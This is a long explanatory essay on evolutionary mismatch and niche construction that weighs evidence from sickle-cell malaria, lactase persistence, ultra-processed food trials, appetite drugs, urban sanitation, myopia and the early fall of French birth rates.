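Much of what people dislike about modern life may have nothing to do with mismatch. Yong and colleagues point out that anxiety under threat, pain after a loss and stress in competition can all come from evolved mechanisms working normally. An animal can be badly suited to its surroundings even in the environment where its species evolved. Water fleas, for example, grow armour when they detect chemicals from predators. Griffiths and Bourrat note that this cue was never perfectly reliable, so some fleas have always grown armour and then lived in pools without predators, where it was no use.

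Griffiths and Bourrat reduce a mismatch claim to a comparison, which we can write as:

f(P, Eₘ) < f(P, Eᵣ)

P is the trait, Eₘ is the organism's current environment, Eᵣ is a reference environment, and f is a measure of how well the trait does. For evolutionary mismatch, Eᵣ is the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. The inequality means that the trait does worse in Eₘ than in Eᵣ, so evidence about the present alone can't establish it.

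Whether something counts as mismatch can depend on the choice of f. Griffiths and Bourrat usually take f to be fitness. Lloyd and colleagues also allow welfare, so a painful disease of old age can count even if it doesn't reduce the number of offspring. For Cofnas, f is how well the trait produces the effect it was selected for. Cofnas lists sugar-free sweetened food as an example of mismatch, while Lloyd and colleagues mention NutraSweet, a brand of sweetener, as a possible remedy for it. Both can be right, since a sweetener defeats the purpose of the taste for sweetness but may still leave an overfed person healthier. An argument that moves from a trait failing at its old function to people being worse off has changed f, and it needs separate evidence that people are worse off.

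Lloyd and colleagues describe what a well-supported claim would include. Researchers should specify the population and the trait, show that the trait existed in the ancestral environment, show that it is associated with some harm in the present one, and identify the mechanism. Ideally, they should also have evidence that the trait is heritable. Every claim about a misfiring drive assumes that the trait was once useful, so it also requires evidence that the trait raised fitness in the past and of how it did so. Few claims will have all of this evidence, and Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree.

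Their model case is aquatic insects, many of which lay eggs on solar panels, where the eggs die. Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. They measured the light reflected from the panels and found it more strongly polarised than light reflected from water, and in choice experiments the insects preferred the panels. When the researchers added white, non-polarising borders, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. The ancestral environment was easy to study because ponds still exist, and the researchers could change the suspected cue and watch the behaviour change with it.

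Human cases are rarely so clear. People who were in the womb during the Dutch famine at the end of the Second World War had more diet-related disease as adults than people born earlier or later. One explanation is that hunger damaged their development. Another is that their bodies prepared before birth for scarcity, but they then had plenty of food. Only the second is a mismatch, and Lloyd and colleagues stress that the two explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers can test.

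Claims about the mind are even harder to establish. About half of players cooperate in an anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that people's social instincts don't account for anonymity because their ancestors always dealt face to face with people they might meet again. His explanation fits the result, but a learned habit of fairness or concern for the other player would also fit.

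Critics call explanations of this kind "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Lloyd and colleagues answer that a just-so story is an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out untested. They add that evolutionary thinking suggests tests that doctors might not otherwise run, such as feeding grain to rodents that normally eat it and to rodents that don't, then comparing their digestion. This is a good defence of the research programme, but it doesn't support any particular untested claim, and many popular claims about modern life are still untested.

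The most direct experiment on human drives would be to create people who dislike sugar and fat and compare them with everyone else in an ancestral setting. Because this is impossible, researchers study small-scale societies that live by hunting, gathering or simple farming. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (2023) requires, as a first test, that a supposed mismatch be more common or more severe in the new environment. It accepts these societies as the best available substitute for past environments, but cautions that they are not themselves ancestral.

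Longman and Shaw make one of the broadest recent claims, that industrialisation may have changed human habitats faster than people can adapt. They say this could harm people by exposing them to new hazards, such as polluted air, and by cutting them off from natural things their bodies need. Their evidence covers reproduction, immunity, thinking and physical strength. In some of the experiments they cite, people had poorer attention and memory after a walk of about 50 minutes in a city than after a similar walk in a forest.

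A brief lapse of attention does not amount to a loss of fitness, and Longman and Shaw acknowledge that people with higher cognitive ability now tend to have fewer children, which they attribute largely to education and later childbearing. They also say that high-quality, reproducible studies are scarce and call for experiments that last days instead of minutes. Even if those experiments confirm that industrial surroundings do harm, much of the harm will have little to do with drives. Air pollution, for example, damages the lungs, but it is a by-product of industry, and people don't produce it to satisfy a drive.

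To establish that people have outbuilt their evolved drives, researchers would have to show that people choose a product for its cue, that the cue used to come with a benefit, and that the product fails to deliver that benefit. Controlled feeding trials can test parts of this for food, because researchers can change what people are served and measure how much they eat. Similar trials on the desire for status or company are much harder to run.

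## The case that people build surroundings that fit them

Laland and Brown accept that every species has some adaptive lag. They reject the claim that technology has changed human surroundings so much and so quickly that modern people have an unusually large lag. They suspect that people have less lag than other primates.

Their paper contributed to an older debate between evolutionary psychologists and human behavioural ecologists. Evolutionary psychologists try to identify mental mechanisms that evolved among hunter-gatherers, and many of them expect those mechanisms to work badly in a modern city. Human behavioural ecologists study people much as they would any other animal. They model which behaviour would lead to the most descendants in given circumstances, then check whether people behave that way. For example, the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that a model developed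 for animals was good at predicting when Kipsigis women in Kenya would marry a man who already had a wife.

In 1987 the evolutionary psychologist Donald Symons objected that such studies don't test claims about adaptations or help us understand the mind. The behavioural ecologists answered that human behaviour is flexible enough to suit a wide range of conditions. Laland, Kendal and Brown (2007), in a paper also called *The Niche Construction Perspective*, criticise both groups. Evolutionary psychologists mostly study Western populations but don't test whether behaviour there is adaptive, because they assume it isn't. Behavioural ecologists mostly study small-scale societies, which may suggest that they too expect their models to do worse in cities.

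Laland and Brown see no evolutionary reason for the models to do worse there. They argue that people build their surroundings to suit themselves, that they solve most of the problems this causes through cultural change, and that genes evolve in response to the rest.

### Cups and central heating

Termites keep the temperature inside their mounds within a narrow range whatever the weather, and people do the same with fires, clothes and air conditioning. Laland and Brown also compare a refrigerator to a squirrel's store of acorns. Many of the selection pressures on a person in a heated flat could be similar to those on a savannah, even though the two places look nothing alike.

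They make the same argument about household objects. A cup is useful to an animal with a hand to grip it and a mouth within reach, and useless to most others. Cups look as they do because people found other designs less useful, not because a gene specifies their shape.

The drinks in the earlier example also get sweeter because people try things and keep what they like. The two views of the human case therefore largely agree about how people shape their surroundings, but they disagree about whether what people like still serves their fitness.

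A claim that surroundings "fit" people therefore needs a standard. Surroundings fit an agent's *wants* when they supply what the agent pursues. They *serve the target* when they bring about what the selection process favours, which for living things is fitness. With warmth, the two nearly coincide. Cold is dangerous, and people who are warm enough stop adding fuel to the fire. Feeling warm without being warm is also fairly hard, although alcohol can cause it for a while. Sweetness is different, because artificial sweeteners taste sweet while supplying little or no energy, and people can keep eating sweet food after they have had enough.

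Building to suit people's wants should be safest when they want what their bodies need and stop wanting it once they have it. This is mostly true of shelter, clothing and drinking water, which are among Laland and Brown's best examples. We can infer much less from these examples about products that supply only a cue to what the body needs.

Laland and Brown also complain that the lag view treats people as passive products of past selection. *More Thumbs Than Rules* similarly ties the view to an assumption that the environment is fixed. This criticism is fair for some versions, but the argument about sellers and buyers assumes that people actively build their surroundings, though not that they build for fitness.

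### Drains and spectacles

People repair much of the damage that earlier building did. Many populations eventually responded to the diseases of crowded towns with drains, sewage works and water treatment. Laland and Brown also cite irrigation against drought and vaccines against epidemics. If the repair works well enough, selection on human genes hardly changes and no lag remains. Glasses, for example, correct short sight. Gene variants that make readers short-sighted may become more common as a result, but they do little harm to carriers who wear glasses.

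Laland and Brown describe the lag that towns caused as temporary, but it could last a long time. *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture* (O'Brien and Laland, 2012) describes how many Europeans' health worsened markedly from roughly 3,000 years ago, once farming was common across the continent. Between about 2,300 and 400 years ago, a period of about 1,900 years or 76 generations, European men became about 7 cm shorter on average. This decline suggests that many children ate badly or were often ill.

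Fixing one problem can also create another. In O'Brien and Laland's example, farming produces surplus food, which people have to store and then protect from pests and other people.

Laland and Brown concede that people may not attempt a repair if it costs too much or if they don't know what they are doing to their environment. People also repair only what bothers them. Typhoid bothers everyone, but a couple who have two children when they could have raised four may be content, and so won't look for a remedy. Cultural repair is therefore good evidence that people protect their health and comfort, but it protects fitness only when a loss of fitness also bothers them.

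### Yam fields and malaria

When culture doesn't solve a problem, Laland and Brown expect natural selection to change the genes. Their main example is the yam growers of West Africa, whose clearings spread malaria.

O'Brien and Laland explain that where Kwa-speaking farmers felled trees, heavy rain left the sunlit pools that the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* needs to breed. The mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite, which invades red blood cells. The sickle-cell allele makes some red cells stiff and curved, and the spleen removes those cells along with any parasites inside them, so one copy of the allele gives some protection against malaria. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, in which stiff cells block small blood vessels.

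Neighbouring Kwa-speakers who farm differently don't show the same increase in the allele, which suggests the clearings were responsible. But malaria was probably older than the clearings. O'Brien and Laland note that a protective mutation in another gene seems to have arisen earlier, perhaps when people crowded around lakes in the Sahara and north-eastern Africa. According to Laland and O'Brien (2010), in *Niche Construction Theory and Archaeology*, mosquitoes now also breed in rainwater that collects in tyres stored outdoors, and the tyre trade has helped to spread malaria and dengue.

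The allele also seems to decline where malaria is absent. About three centuries ago, Dutch settlers took enslaved West Africans to Curaçao, which has always been free of malaria, and to the neighbouring mainland, much of which was swampy and full of malarial mosquitoes. By the mid-1960s the frequency of the allele was 6.5% on Curaçao and 18.5% on the mainland. O'Brien and Laland call this clear evidence of relaxed selection. It is good evidence, but the two groups may have started with different frequencies.

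Curaçao also shows that whether people fit their surroundings depends on the standard of fit. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) defines mismatch as a state in which once-adaptive alleles are no longer favoured in a new environment. By that definition, islanders who carry the sickle-cell allele are mismatched, even though a place without malaria is better for them.

Laland and Brown say that the genetic change among the yam growers restored adaptiveness. The textbook model of an allele that helps in one copy and harms in two allows a rough check. Let s be the fraction of fitness that malaria costs people with no copies, and t the fraction that sickle-cell disease costs people with two. Suppose that people with one copy suffer from neither. The allele then settles at the frequency

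q = s / (s + t)

and average fitness, compared with a population that has no malaria, is

1 − st / (s + t)

If malaria reduces fitness by 10% (s = 0.1) and nobody with sickle-cell disease lives to have children (t = 1), the sickle-cell allele settles at a frequency of about 9%. Average fitness is then about 91% of its level without malaria, compared with 90% if the allele had never existed, so selection has recovered about one percentage point of a ten-point loss.

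In this model, selection always recovers a fraction q of the loss, which is small when the allele is uncommon. The yams may have fed enough extra people to outweigh the whole loss, but that would be a benefit of the crop and not of the genetic response.

O'Brien and Laland suggest, from a model inspired by the yam growers, that the farmers' way of growing crops might have spread partly because it caused disease. If children tend to get from their farming parents both the habit of planting and the allele that protects against malaria, malaria favours the allele and the habit spreads with it. A harmful practice can therefore become common through the same feedback that Laland and Brown expect to restore the fit between people and their surroundings.

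### Milk

Dairying is a better example of genes catching up. Adults with *lactase persistence* can digest fresh milk because they still make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. They make up more than 95% of some northern European populations. O'Brien and Laland report that the allele behind European persistence was missing from the DNA of early European farmers who lived 7,000 to 8,000 years ago. Pots of about the same age from north-western Anatolia contain traces of milk fat, so people there were using milk when very few adults could digest it fresh.

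They probably turned much of their milk into cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose. Fats from raw milk break down quickly in buried pots, so the surviving traces suggest processed milk. By changing the milk to suit their digestion, they would have weakened selection for lactase persistence. The allele would have helped most in groups that were short of food and drank some of their milk fresh. Disease could add to the advantage, because fresh milk gives diarrhoea to people without the allele, and untreated diarrhoea can kill, especially children.

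Lactase persistence evolved separately at least three times in Africa and once in Europe, which is strong evidence that milk-drinking was the cause. In a study of Scandinavians, the estimated advantage of carrying its allele was 9% to 19%, among the largest known for any human gene. Even so, by the earlier calculation, a variant with a 10% advantage takes about 2,400 years to go from rare to nearly universal, which is fast for evolution but almost ten times as long as the industrial age has lasted so far.

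Milk drinking also had to continue from one generation to the next. In a model by Marcus Feldman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, the allele becomes common within a few hundred generations if the children of milk drinkers reliably drink milk too. If many of them don't, the allele spreads only under unrealistically strong selection. Populations can therefore adapt genetically to a food that stays in the diet for thousands of years, but are much less likely to adapt to one that manufacturers reformulate every decade.

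Farming changed other genes as well. Laland and O'Brien describe how people from populations that traditionally eat a lot of starch have, on average, more copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. According to Griffiths and Bourrat, James Neel suggested in the 1950s that Europeans might have partly adapted to richer diets and that rapid modernisation could do more harm elsewhere.

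O'Brien and Laland cite 27 genes that may have changed in response to farmed food and 30 in response to diseases that farming spread. They caution that the methods are not foolproof and that each case needs follow-up. If the list is right, it supports both views. The genes responded, as Laland and Brown say, but only because farming had left many people poorly suited to their food and exposed to new diseases.

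### One standard deviation in 25 generations

Genes can keep the lag small only if they change quickly. Laland and Brown rely on a review of 63 studies of natural selection in 62 species, with more than 2,500 estimates. The median selection gradient, which is the slope of fitness against a trait, was 0.16. At that value, an individual one standard deviation above the average is about 16% fitter than an average one. Laland and Brown report that selection this strong would shift the trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for people.

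The standard formula for the response is

change per generation = h² × selection gradient

where h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes parents pass on. A shift of one standard deviation in 25 generations is 0.04 per generation, which requires a heritability of 0.25. That is a reasonable value for many traits. In the ten generations since industry began, such a trait would have moved by 0.4 standard deviations.

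This is faster than the earlier calculation for a single rare variant implies. A trait that depends on many genes can start to change immediately, because the population already contains many versions of those genes. Appetite therefore need not evolve slowly just because many genes affect it.

Evolutionary psychologists still hold the older view. Twenty years after Laland and Brown, Yong and colleagues say that adaptive traits typically take thousands of generations to evolve. Both figures could be right, because a new mental mechanism might well take that long, but weakening an appetite that already varies from person to person could take far fewer generations.

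*Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011) repeats the 25-generation estimate but adds that fast evolution is "far from inevitable". If a trait had moved 0.04 standard deviations every generation since farming began, 480 generations ago, it would have moved about 19 standard deviations, which for height is more than a metre. Selection this strong must therefore usually weaken or reverse before long, as it did in the Galápagos finches. The 25-generation estimate is for how fast genes can respond while selection stays steady, so it shouldn't be read as their usual speed.

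For genes to change, selection also has to act against the trait. If overeating causes disease mainly after people have finished having children, selection will do little to weaken the appetite. Amatori credits the founders of evolutionary medicine with the idea that selection produces bodies good enough to reproduce but not ideal for long-term health. Good medicine weakens selection further by keeping people alive and fertile despite the disease, so better cultural repair leads to less genetic change.

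Laland, Kendal and Brown cite genome scans in which nearly two thousand human genes show signs of strong recent selection. Genes involved in nerve cell function account for more than 15% of the inferred selection events, which counts against the idea that the human mind stopped evolving in the Stone Age. But a gene that is active in nerve cells may have nothing to do with appetite, and Laland and Brown point out that the genes behind most proposed mental mechanisms are unknown. Both sides can therefore only guess how fast a particular drive could change.

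### Growing numbers and a few exceptions

Laland and Brown's main evidence is the growth of the human population. They argue that if modern behaviour were mostly maladaptive, human numbers should fall. Instead, the population grew rapidly after the Pleistocene ended about 10,000 years ago. This growth came with farming, technology and medicine, which also made modern surroundings so unlike ancestral ones. Falling birth rates have since made the evidence harder to interpret, but the argument is hard to dismiss as an account of the last 10,000 years.

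Population growth counts most strongly against the claim that modern surroundings have lowered human fitness overall. It is much weaker evidence about any particular drive, because it combines the effects of everything that changed. Suppose that better food supplies and medicine double the number of children who survive to adulthood, while two misfiring drives each reduce births by 10%. The population still grows, because 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, and someone who saw only the total would not detect either reduction.

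Laland and Brown partly recognise this problem, noting that growth measures absolute fitness, whereas most evolutionary biologists study relative fitness (how well one variant does against another). They reply that modern practices clearly do better than Pleistocene ones, but this compares whole ways of life. To find out whether the taste for sugar now reduces fitness, researchers would have to compare people with stronger and weaker tastes for it in the same modern town.

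Population growth is also a poor guide to wellbeing. O'Brien and Laland describe skeletons from a period when farming supported many more people, but those people were shorter and had worse teeth than the people before them.

Laland and Brown accept that the fit is imperfect. They mention drug abuse and religious celibacy as maladaptive behaviour, and they accept Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's argument that some harmful customs will always spread, because checking whether a custom is useful takes effort and people who copy others will sometimes copy something bad. They also accept that the taste for salt, fat and sugar shows a real adaptive lag. Our ancestors probably valued these foods because they were scarce, but people still crave them now that they are plentiful, and sometimes eat enough to become ill. Laland and Brown suggest that diet pills, other medication or genetic engineering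 might eventually fix this. Newer appetite-reducing drugs are an early test of this idea.

They call such cases exceptions, and these are probably a small share of everything people have built. Drains, roofs and saucepans far outnumber products that supply the cue a drive responds to without the benefit. But on the mismatch view, such products should cluster where people have worked hardest to satisfy a strong drive and where its cue is easy to supply on its own. A small number of them could take up a large part of people's diets and time.

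## Processed food and cities as tests

More than half of the energy in the British diet comes from ultra-processed food, according to *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025). The term comes from Nova, a scheme that classifies food by how manufacturers make it, not by its nutrients. Nova's ultra-processed group covers industrial mixtures of extracted ingredients and additives, which include mass-produced bread and fortified plant milk as well as sweets and soft drinks. These foods suit buyers because they are cheap, keep well and rarely cause food poisoning, but the mismatch view predicts that people's appetites will still respond to them wrongly.

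### Twenty people on a ward

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, ran the first randomised trial of whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more and gain weight. They kept ten men and ten women on a research ward in Maryland for four weeks. Each person ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The kitchen offered twice the energy each person needed, and people ate as much as they liked. The main meals on the two diets matched closely in energy, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

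People ate 508 more kilocalories (the "calories" on a food label) per day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. They ate more even though they rated the two diets about equally pleasant and felt no hungrier or fuller on either.

In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, researchers reanalysed the same data to see which foods people had chosen. According to Powers Health's *Whole foods diet allows folks to eat more while cutting calories* (2026), people on the unprocessed diet ate 57% more food by weight but took in less energy, because they filled up on fruit and vegetables and ate less of the steak, pasta and cream. The researchers suggest that people have an inbuilt "nutritional intelligence". A simpler explanation is that vegetables fill the stomach, but that doesn't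 explain why people chose them over higher-calorie foods.

Either way, the same people, following their appetites, lost weight on the unprocessed menu and gained weight on the ultra-processed one. A mismatch claim requires this kind of comparison, but the unprocessed menu is only a rough substitute for ancestral food, since it included baked cod with salad and the researchers priced its ingredients at a supermarket. Supermarkets already sell food that people can eat to appetite without gaining weight, though the ingredients for a week of unprocessed meals cost about $151, against $106 for the ultra-processed ones.

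The excess shrank slightly, to 459 kcal a day in the second week. Griffiths and Bourrat describe several ways in which organisms keep up with a changing environment, from bodily self-regulation, the fastest, to natural selection, the slowest. The two-week diet was too short to show whether self-regulation would have caught up within a few more weeks, but three billion people are now overweight or obese, so for many people it evidently doesn't catch up.

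Later trials used the same crossover design, in which everyone eats both diets. Hamano, Sawada and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake*, repeated the comparison with Japanese men. Dicken and colleagues ran the UPDATE trial, in which people ate at home and both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, compared two ultra-processed diets, one of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly and the other of foods people eat quickly.

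| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 adults on a ward | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 overweight or obese men | 1 week | 814 kcal a day more, and 1.1 kg more weight gain, on ultra-processed food |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55 overweight or obese adults | 8 weeks | Weight fell 1.05% on ultra-processed food and 2.06% on minimally processed food |
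| Forde and colleagues | 41 adults, mostly of normal weight | 2 weeks | 369 kcal a day less on the slowly eaten diet |

The UPDATE result is evidence against the idea that processing alone makes people fat. Before the trial, participants got about two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food. They lost weight on a trial diet that was also high in ultra-processed food but met nutritional guidelines. They lost about twice as much on minimally processed food, but ten people dropped out during that diet and nobody dropped out during the other. Participants also rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower.

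Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, complains with some justification that commentators overlook findings like these. For example, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that LDL cholesterol improved more on UPDATE's minimally processed diet, although Dicken and colleagues had found the reverse.

### Density, speed and flavour

The leading explanation for the extra eating is energy density, the amount of energy in each gram of food. Hall and colleagues matched the energy density of their two sets of meals only by dissolving fibre in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, and drinks do little to make people feel full. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* argues that energy density confounds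 all three of the two-diet trials it reviews, so nobody can separate its effect from that of processing.

Eating speed also affects how much people eat. According to *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, people on Hall's ward took in 48 kcal a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 31 on the other. Soft food needs little chewing, so people can swallow a lot of it before they start to feel full. Forde and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they compared diets that differed in texture but had the same energy density and were both about 95% ultra-processed. Texture alone seems to have produced a gap in daily calorie intake nearly three-quarters the size of the one Hall found.

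But their slow diet also offered more of its energy as protein (21% against 16%). Forde and colleagues report that differences in nutrients did not account for the result, but some researchers think that people keep eating until they have had a certain amount of protein. On Hall's ward, people ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, and all the extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat. The ultra-processed diet offered 14% of its energy as protein and the unprocessed diet 15.6%. Someone who wanted a fixed amount of protein would therefore have to eat 11% more of the ultra-processed diet (15.6 / 14 = 1.11), or roughly 280 kcal a day extra for a person who normally eats 2,500. Hall and colleagues calculate that this effect could explain at most about half of the excess. If this effect is real, the appetite for protein is working normally and the surplus energy is a side effect.

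Manufacturers also make *hyperpalatable* foods, which combine fat with sugar, or fat with salt, in proportions that are rare in whole foods. This explanation is the closest to the supernormal stimuli of animal research. Hall's trial gave it little support, since people didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as more pleasant. But such ratings may be a poor guide to why someone keeps eating crisps.

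Hall told CSPI, a US consumer group, that his next trial would try to separate the effects of calorie density, hyperpalatability and eating speed. Biotech Hunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 participants, an unprocessed diet and three ultra-processed diets. One is high in both energy density and hyperpalatable foods, another is high only in energy density, and the last is low in both. If people overeat on the first two and not on the last, manufacturers could in principle prevent the overeating without giving up processing.

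Ultra-processed food may also change appetite itself. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on each of two diets, one of which was 81% ultra-processed. The researchers set the amounts to keep participants' weight stable, then let them eat freely from a buffet. Overall, the earlier diet made no difference to how much they ate, although the youngest participants may have eaten more after the ultra-processed one. These results roughly fit the mismatch view, which attributes overeating to the available food and assumes that appetite itself is unchanged.

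These trials all measure eating or weight, which are only indirect measures of fitness. A Copenhagen team used a more direct one, sperm quality, in 43 young men who ate an ultra-processed and an unprocessed diet for three weeks each. Louie reports that sperm quality showed no statistically significant decline, but that three weeks is less time than sperm take to develop. He also notes that the ultra-processed diet had 51 g of added sugar per 1,000 kcal and the unprocessed diet 2.5 g, so the diets differed in more than processing. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* adds that the men's weight differed between the diets because they lost weight on the unprocessed diet, not because they gained weight on the ultra-processed one.

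The trials therefore support one part of the mismatch view, that ordinary appetites let people overeat some of the foods that people make and sell. They don't show that this overeating lowers how many children people have.

### Sweeteners, advice and appetite drugs

Many people don't want to gain weight, and they want the illnesses that follow even less. Yet England's 14 government obesity strategies since 1992 have had little success, according to Dicken and colleagues, who also report that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow the national dietary recommendations.

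Non-caloric sweeteners require less effort from people. A diet drink supplies the proxy, sweetness, without the benefit, energy, and people buy it for exactly this reason. Someone who has already eaten enough doesn't need more energy, so the broken link between sweetness and energy partly makes up for the broken link between wanting sweetness and needing energy.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. A 2023 World Health Organization review found that, in short trials, people who used sweeteners in place of sugar lost a small amount of weight. But long-running observational studies linked sweeteners to obesity and diabetes, possibly because people who are already gaining weight are more likely to switch to them. The organisation advised against using sweeteners to control weight.

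Drugs such as semaglutide are the kind of medical remedy Laland and Brown had in mind. They imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and people who take them feel full sooner and think about food less. In the main trial of semaglutide for obesity, participants taking it lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% on a placebo. A year after stopping the drug, they had regained about two-thirds of what they had lost.

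The effect is harder to see across a whole country. About 13% of American adults had obesity in the early 1960s. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which weighs and measures people, put the figure at 40.3% for 2021 to 2023. Gallup, which asks people for their height and weight, found that the rate fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while the share of adults who had used these drugs to lose weight rose to about 12%. The timing is consistent with the drugs causing the fall, but self-reported weights are unreliable and other things changed in those years.

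If the fall is real and the drugs caused it, Laland and Brown were right that technology would repair this lag, and the repair came about two generations after obesity began to climb. Genes have had too little time to respond. The drugs weaken the appetite but leave the food unchanged, and they work only while people keep taking them.

### Crowds, waste and tuberculosis

People in towns live close together, which exposes them to each other's breath and waste. People who survive measles gain lasting immunity, so the virus soon runs out of people to infect in a village, but in a large city enough babies are born to keep it circulating. Cholera and typhoid spread when faeces contaminate drinking water, which happens easily when a well is next to a cesspit.

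London shows how a city can damage its residents' health and later repair much of the damage. William Farr, who compiled the government's death statistics, calculated in the 1840s that a baby born in London could expect to live 37 years, compared with 45 in Surrey, the mostly rural county next to it. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849. The city then built sewers that carried its waste well downstream. Its last cholera epidemic, in 1866, killed over 5,000 people, most of them in the East End, where the new sewers weren't yet working and the water supply was contaminated. By the early twentieth century most of the gap in life expectancy had closed, although historians disagree about how much of this was due to sanitation and how much to better food and housing.

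People moved to London for work and company, and disease was a by-product of so many people living close together. Cities are therefore weak evidence about whether drives misfire, but they are good evidence about how long people can live with the harm their own building does. Some regions have had towns for more than 6,500 years, or at least 260 generations, but effective sewers and clean water have existed for only about six generations. Laland and Brown allow for delays when people don't understand what they are doing to their environment. That was the case in London, where most of the officials who wanted sewers believed that foul air caused cholera. Parliament acted after the hot summer of 1858, when the smell of the Thames reached the House of Commons. Along with the smell, the sewers removed the actual cause of cholera, which was sewage in the drinking water.

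During those thousands of years, selection had time to act on human genes. Ian Barnes and colleagues (2011) looked for traces of it in a variant of SLC11A1, a gene that helps immune cells deal with bacteria living inside them. The variant is linked to resistance to tuberculosis and leprosy. As *Human major infections* describes, they compared regions first settled at different times, from over 6,500 years ago to modern times. The variant was more common where settlement was older, even when they allowed for shared ancestry between the populations.

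We would expect this if town life selected for resistance, but regions with old towns also tend to have a long history of farming and living with livestock, so towns may not be the whole reason. The link between the gene and tuberculosis isn't entirely secure either. *SLC11A1 (NRAMP1) Polymorphisms and Tuberculosis Susceptibility* traces it to a 1998 report from West Africa and describes later studies as inconsistent. *Cell-Type Specific Determinants of NRAMP1 Expression in Professional Phagocytes* expresses more confidence in the link for this gene, but cautions that nobody has established whether the gene affects catching the infection or falling ill from it later.

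Ancient DNA offers more direct evidence because it shows how a variant's frequency changed over time. In *Human ancient DNA analyses reveal the high burden of tuberculosis in Europeans*, Kerner, Laval and colleagues (2021) tracked a variant of another gene, TYK2, that makes tuberculosis more likely in people who inherit two copies. They estimate that selection against it became strong about 2,000 years ago and that having two copies reduced fitness by about 20%.

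Even selection that strong can help a population very little. Suppose that 9% of the copies of a gene are harmful, but only to people who have two of them. With random mating, 0.8% of people have two. After 80 generations (2,000 years) in which those people have a 20% disadvantage, harmful copies fall to about 4% of the total, and the share of people with two falls to about 0.14%. The change matters a great deal to the affected families, but it raises the population's average fitness by little more than a tenth of one percent. By contrast, London closed most of an eight-year gap in life expectancy in about three generations.

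Both genes and culture responded to crowd diseases, but culture responded much faster once people had something that worked. This supports Laland and Brown's view of repair, with the large qualification that the repair took thousands of years. The repair may also have done some harm. Amatori describes the view that immune systems adapted to frequent infection can overreact when sanitation, antibiotics and vaccines remove most of it, and that this contributes to allergies and autoimmune disease.

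### Short sight

In some East Asian cities, 80% to 90% of young people are short-sighted by the time they leave school. Two or three generations ago the figure was probably 10% to 20%. Genes can't have changed that quickly, so the cause must lie in how children live.

A child's eye grows until images focus on the retina at the back. In most short-sighted people the eye has grown too long, so distant things blur. Griffiths and Bourrat call this kind of failure *evolutionary developmental mismatch*, in which a mechanism that guides growth relies on an environmental cue and goes wrong in many individuals at once when the environment changes. For the eye, one likely cue is daylight, since bright light seems to slow the eye's growth and schoolchildren spend most of the day indoors. Reading at close range may also matter.

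Mingguang He and colleagues tested the daylight explanation in twelve primary schools in Guangzhou, China. Six schools added a 40-minute outdoor class to every school day, and six made no change. After three years, about 30% of the children in the schools with the extra class had become short-sighted, compared with about 40% in the other schools. Outdoor time therefore prevents some short sight, and longer periods outdoors might prevent more, but most of the children who would have become short-sighted without the class still did.

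Short sight is a by-product, like cholera, and it shows unusually clearly that people tend to repair the harms they notice. Spectacle-makers have sold lenses for it for about 500 years. A person who can't read a sign notices at once and will pay for a remedy, just as members of Parliament paid for sewers when they could smell the river. None of these people were trying to leave more descendants. Spectacles still leave the eye too long, which in severe cases can lead to a detached retina or glaucoma decades later. Nobody can feel an eye getting longer, and schools began to test ways of preventing it only in the last few decades.

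## Contraception and falling birth rates as a test

Selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to children. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and couples use it knowing that they will leave fewer descendants. It is therefore the standard example of a proxy becoming separated from its target, and writers on AI safety often use it.

Heidi Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares the adaptive-lag explanation with several others. It holds that natural selection never shaped people to choose the family size that would leave the most descendants. A desire for sex and some affection for babies would have been enough to keep people reproducing until modern contraception separated sex from birth. If adaptive lag fully explains the decline, birth rates should have started to fall when modern contraception arrived.

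### Birth rates fell before the pill

Birth rates fell much earlier in France. The decline was under way by about 1800, when French women had roughly four and a half children each, and by 1850 they had about three and a half. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. Manufacturers didn't make rubber condoms until the 1850s, and the contraceptive pill didn't go on sale until 1960.

Both methods require people to give up some sexual pleasure, so someone who wanted only sex would not have used them. French couples must have wanted small families for some other reason, and strongly enough to restrain a drive that later methods let people satisfy more freely.

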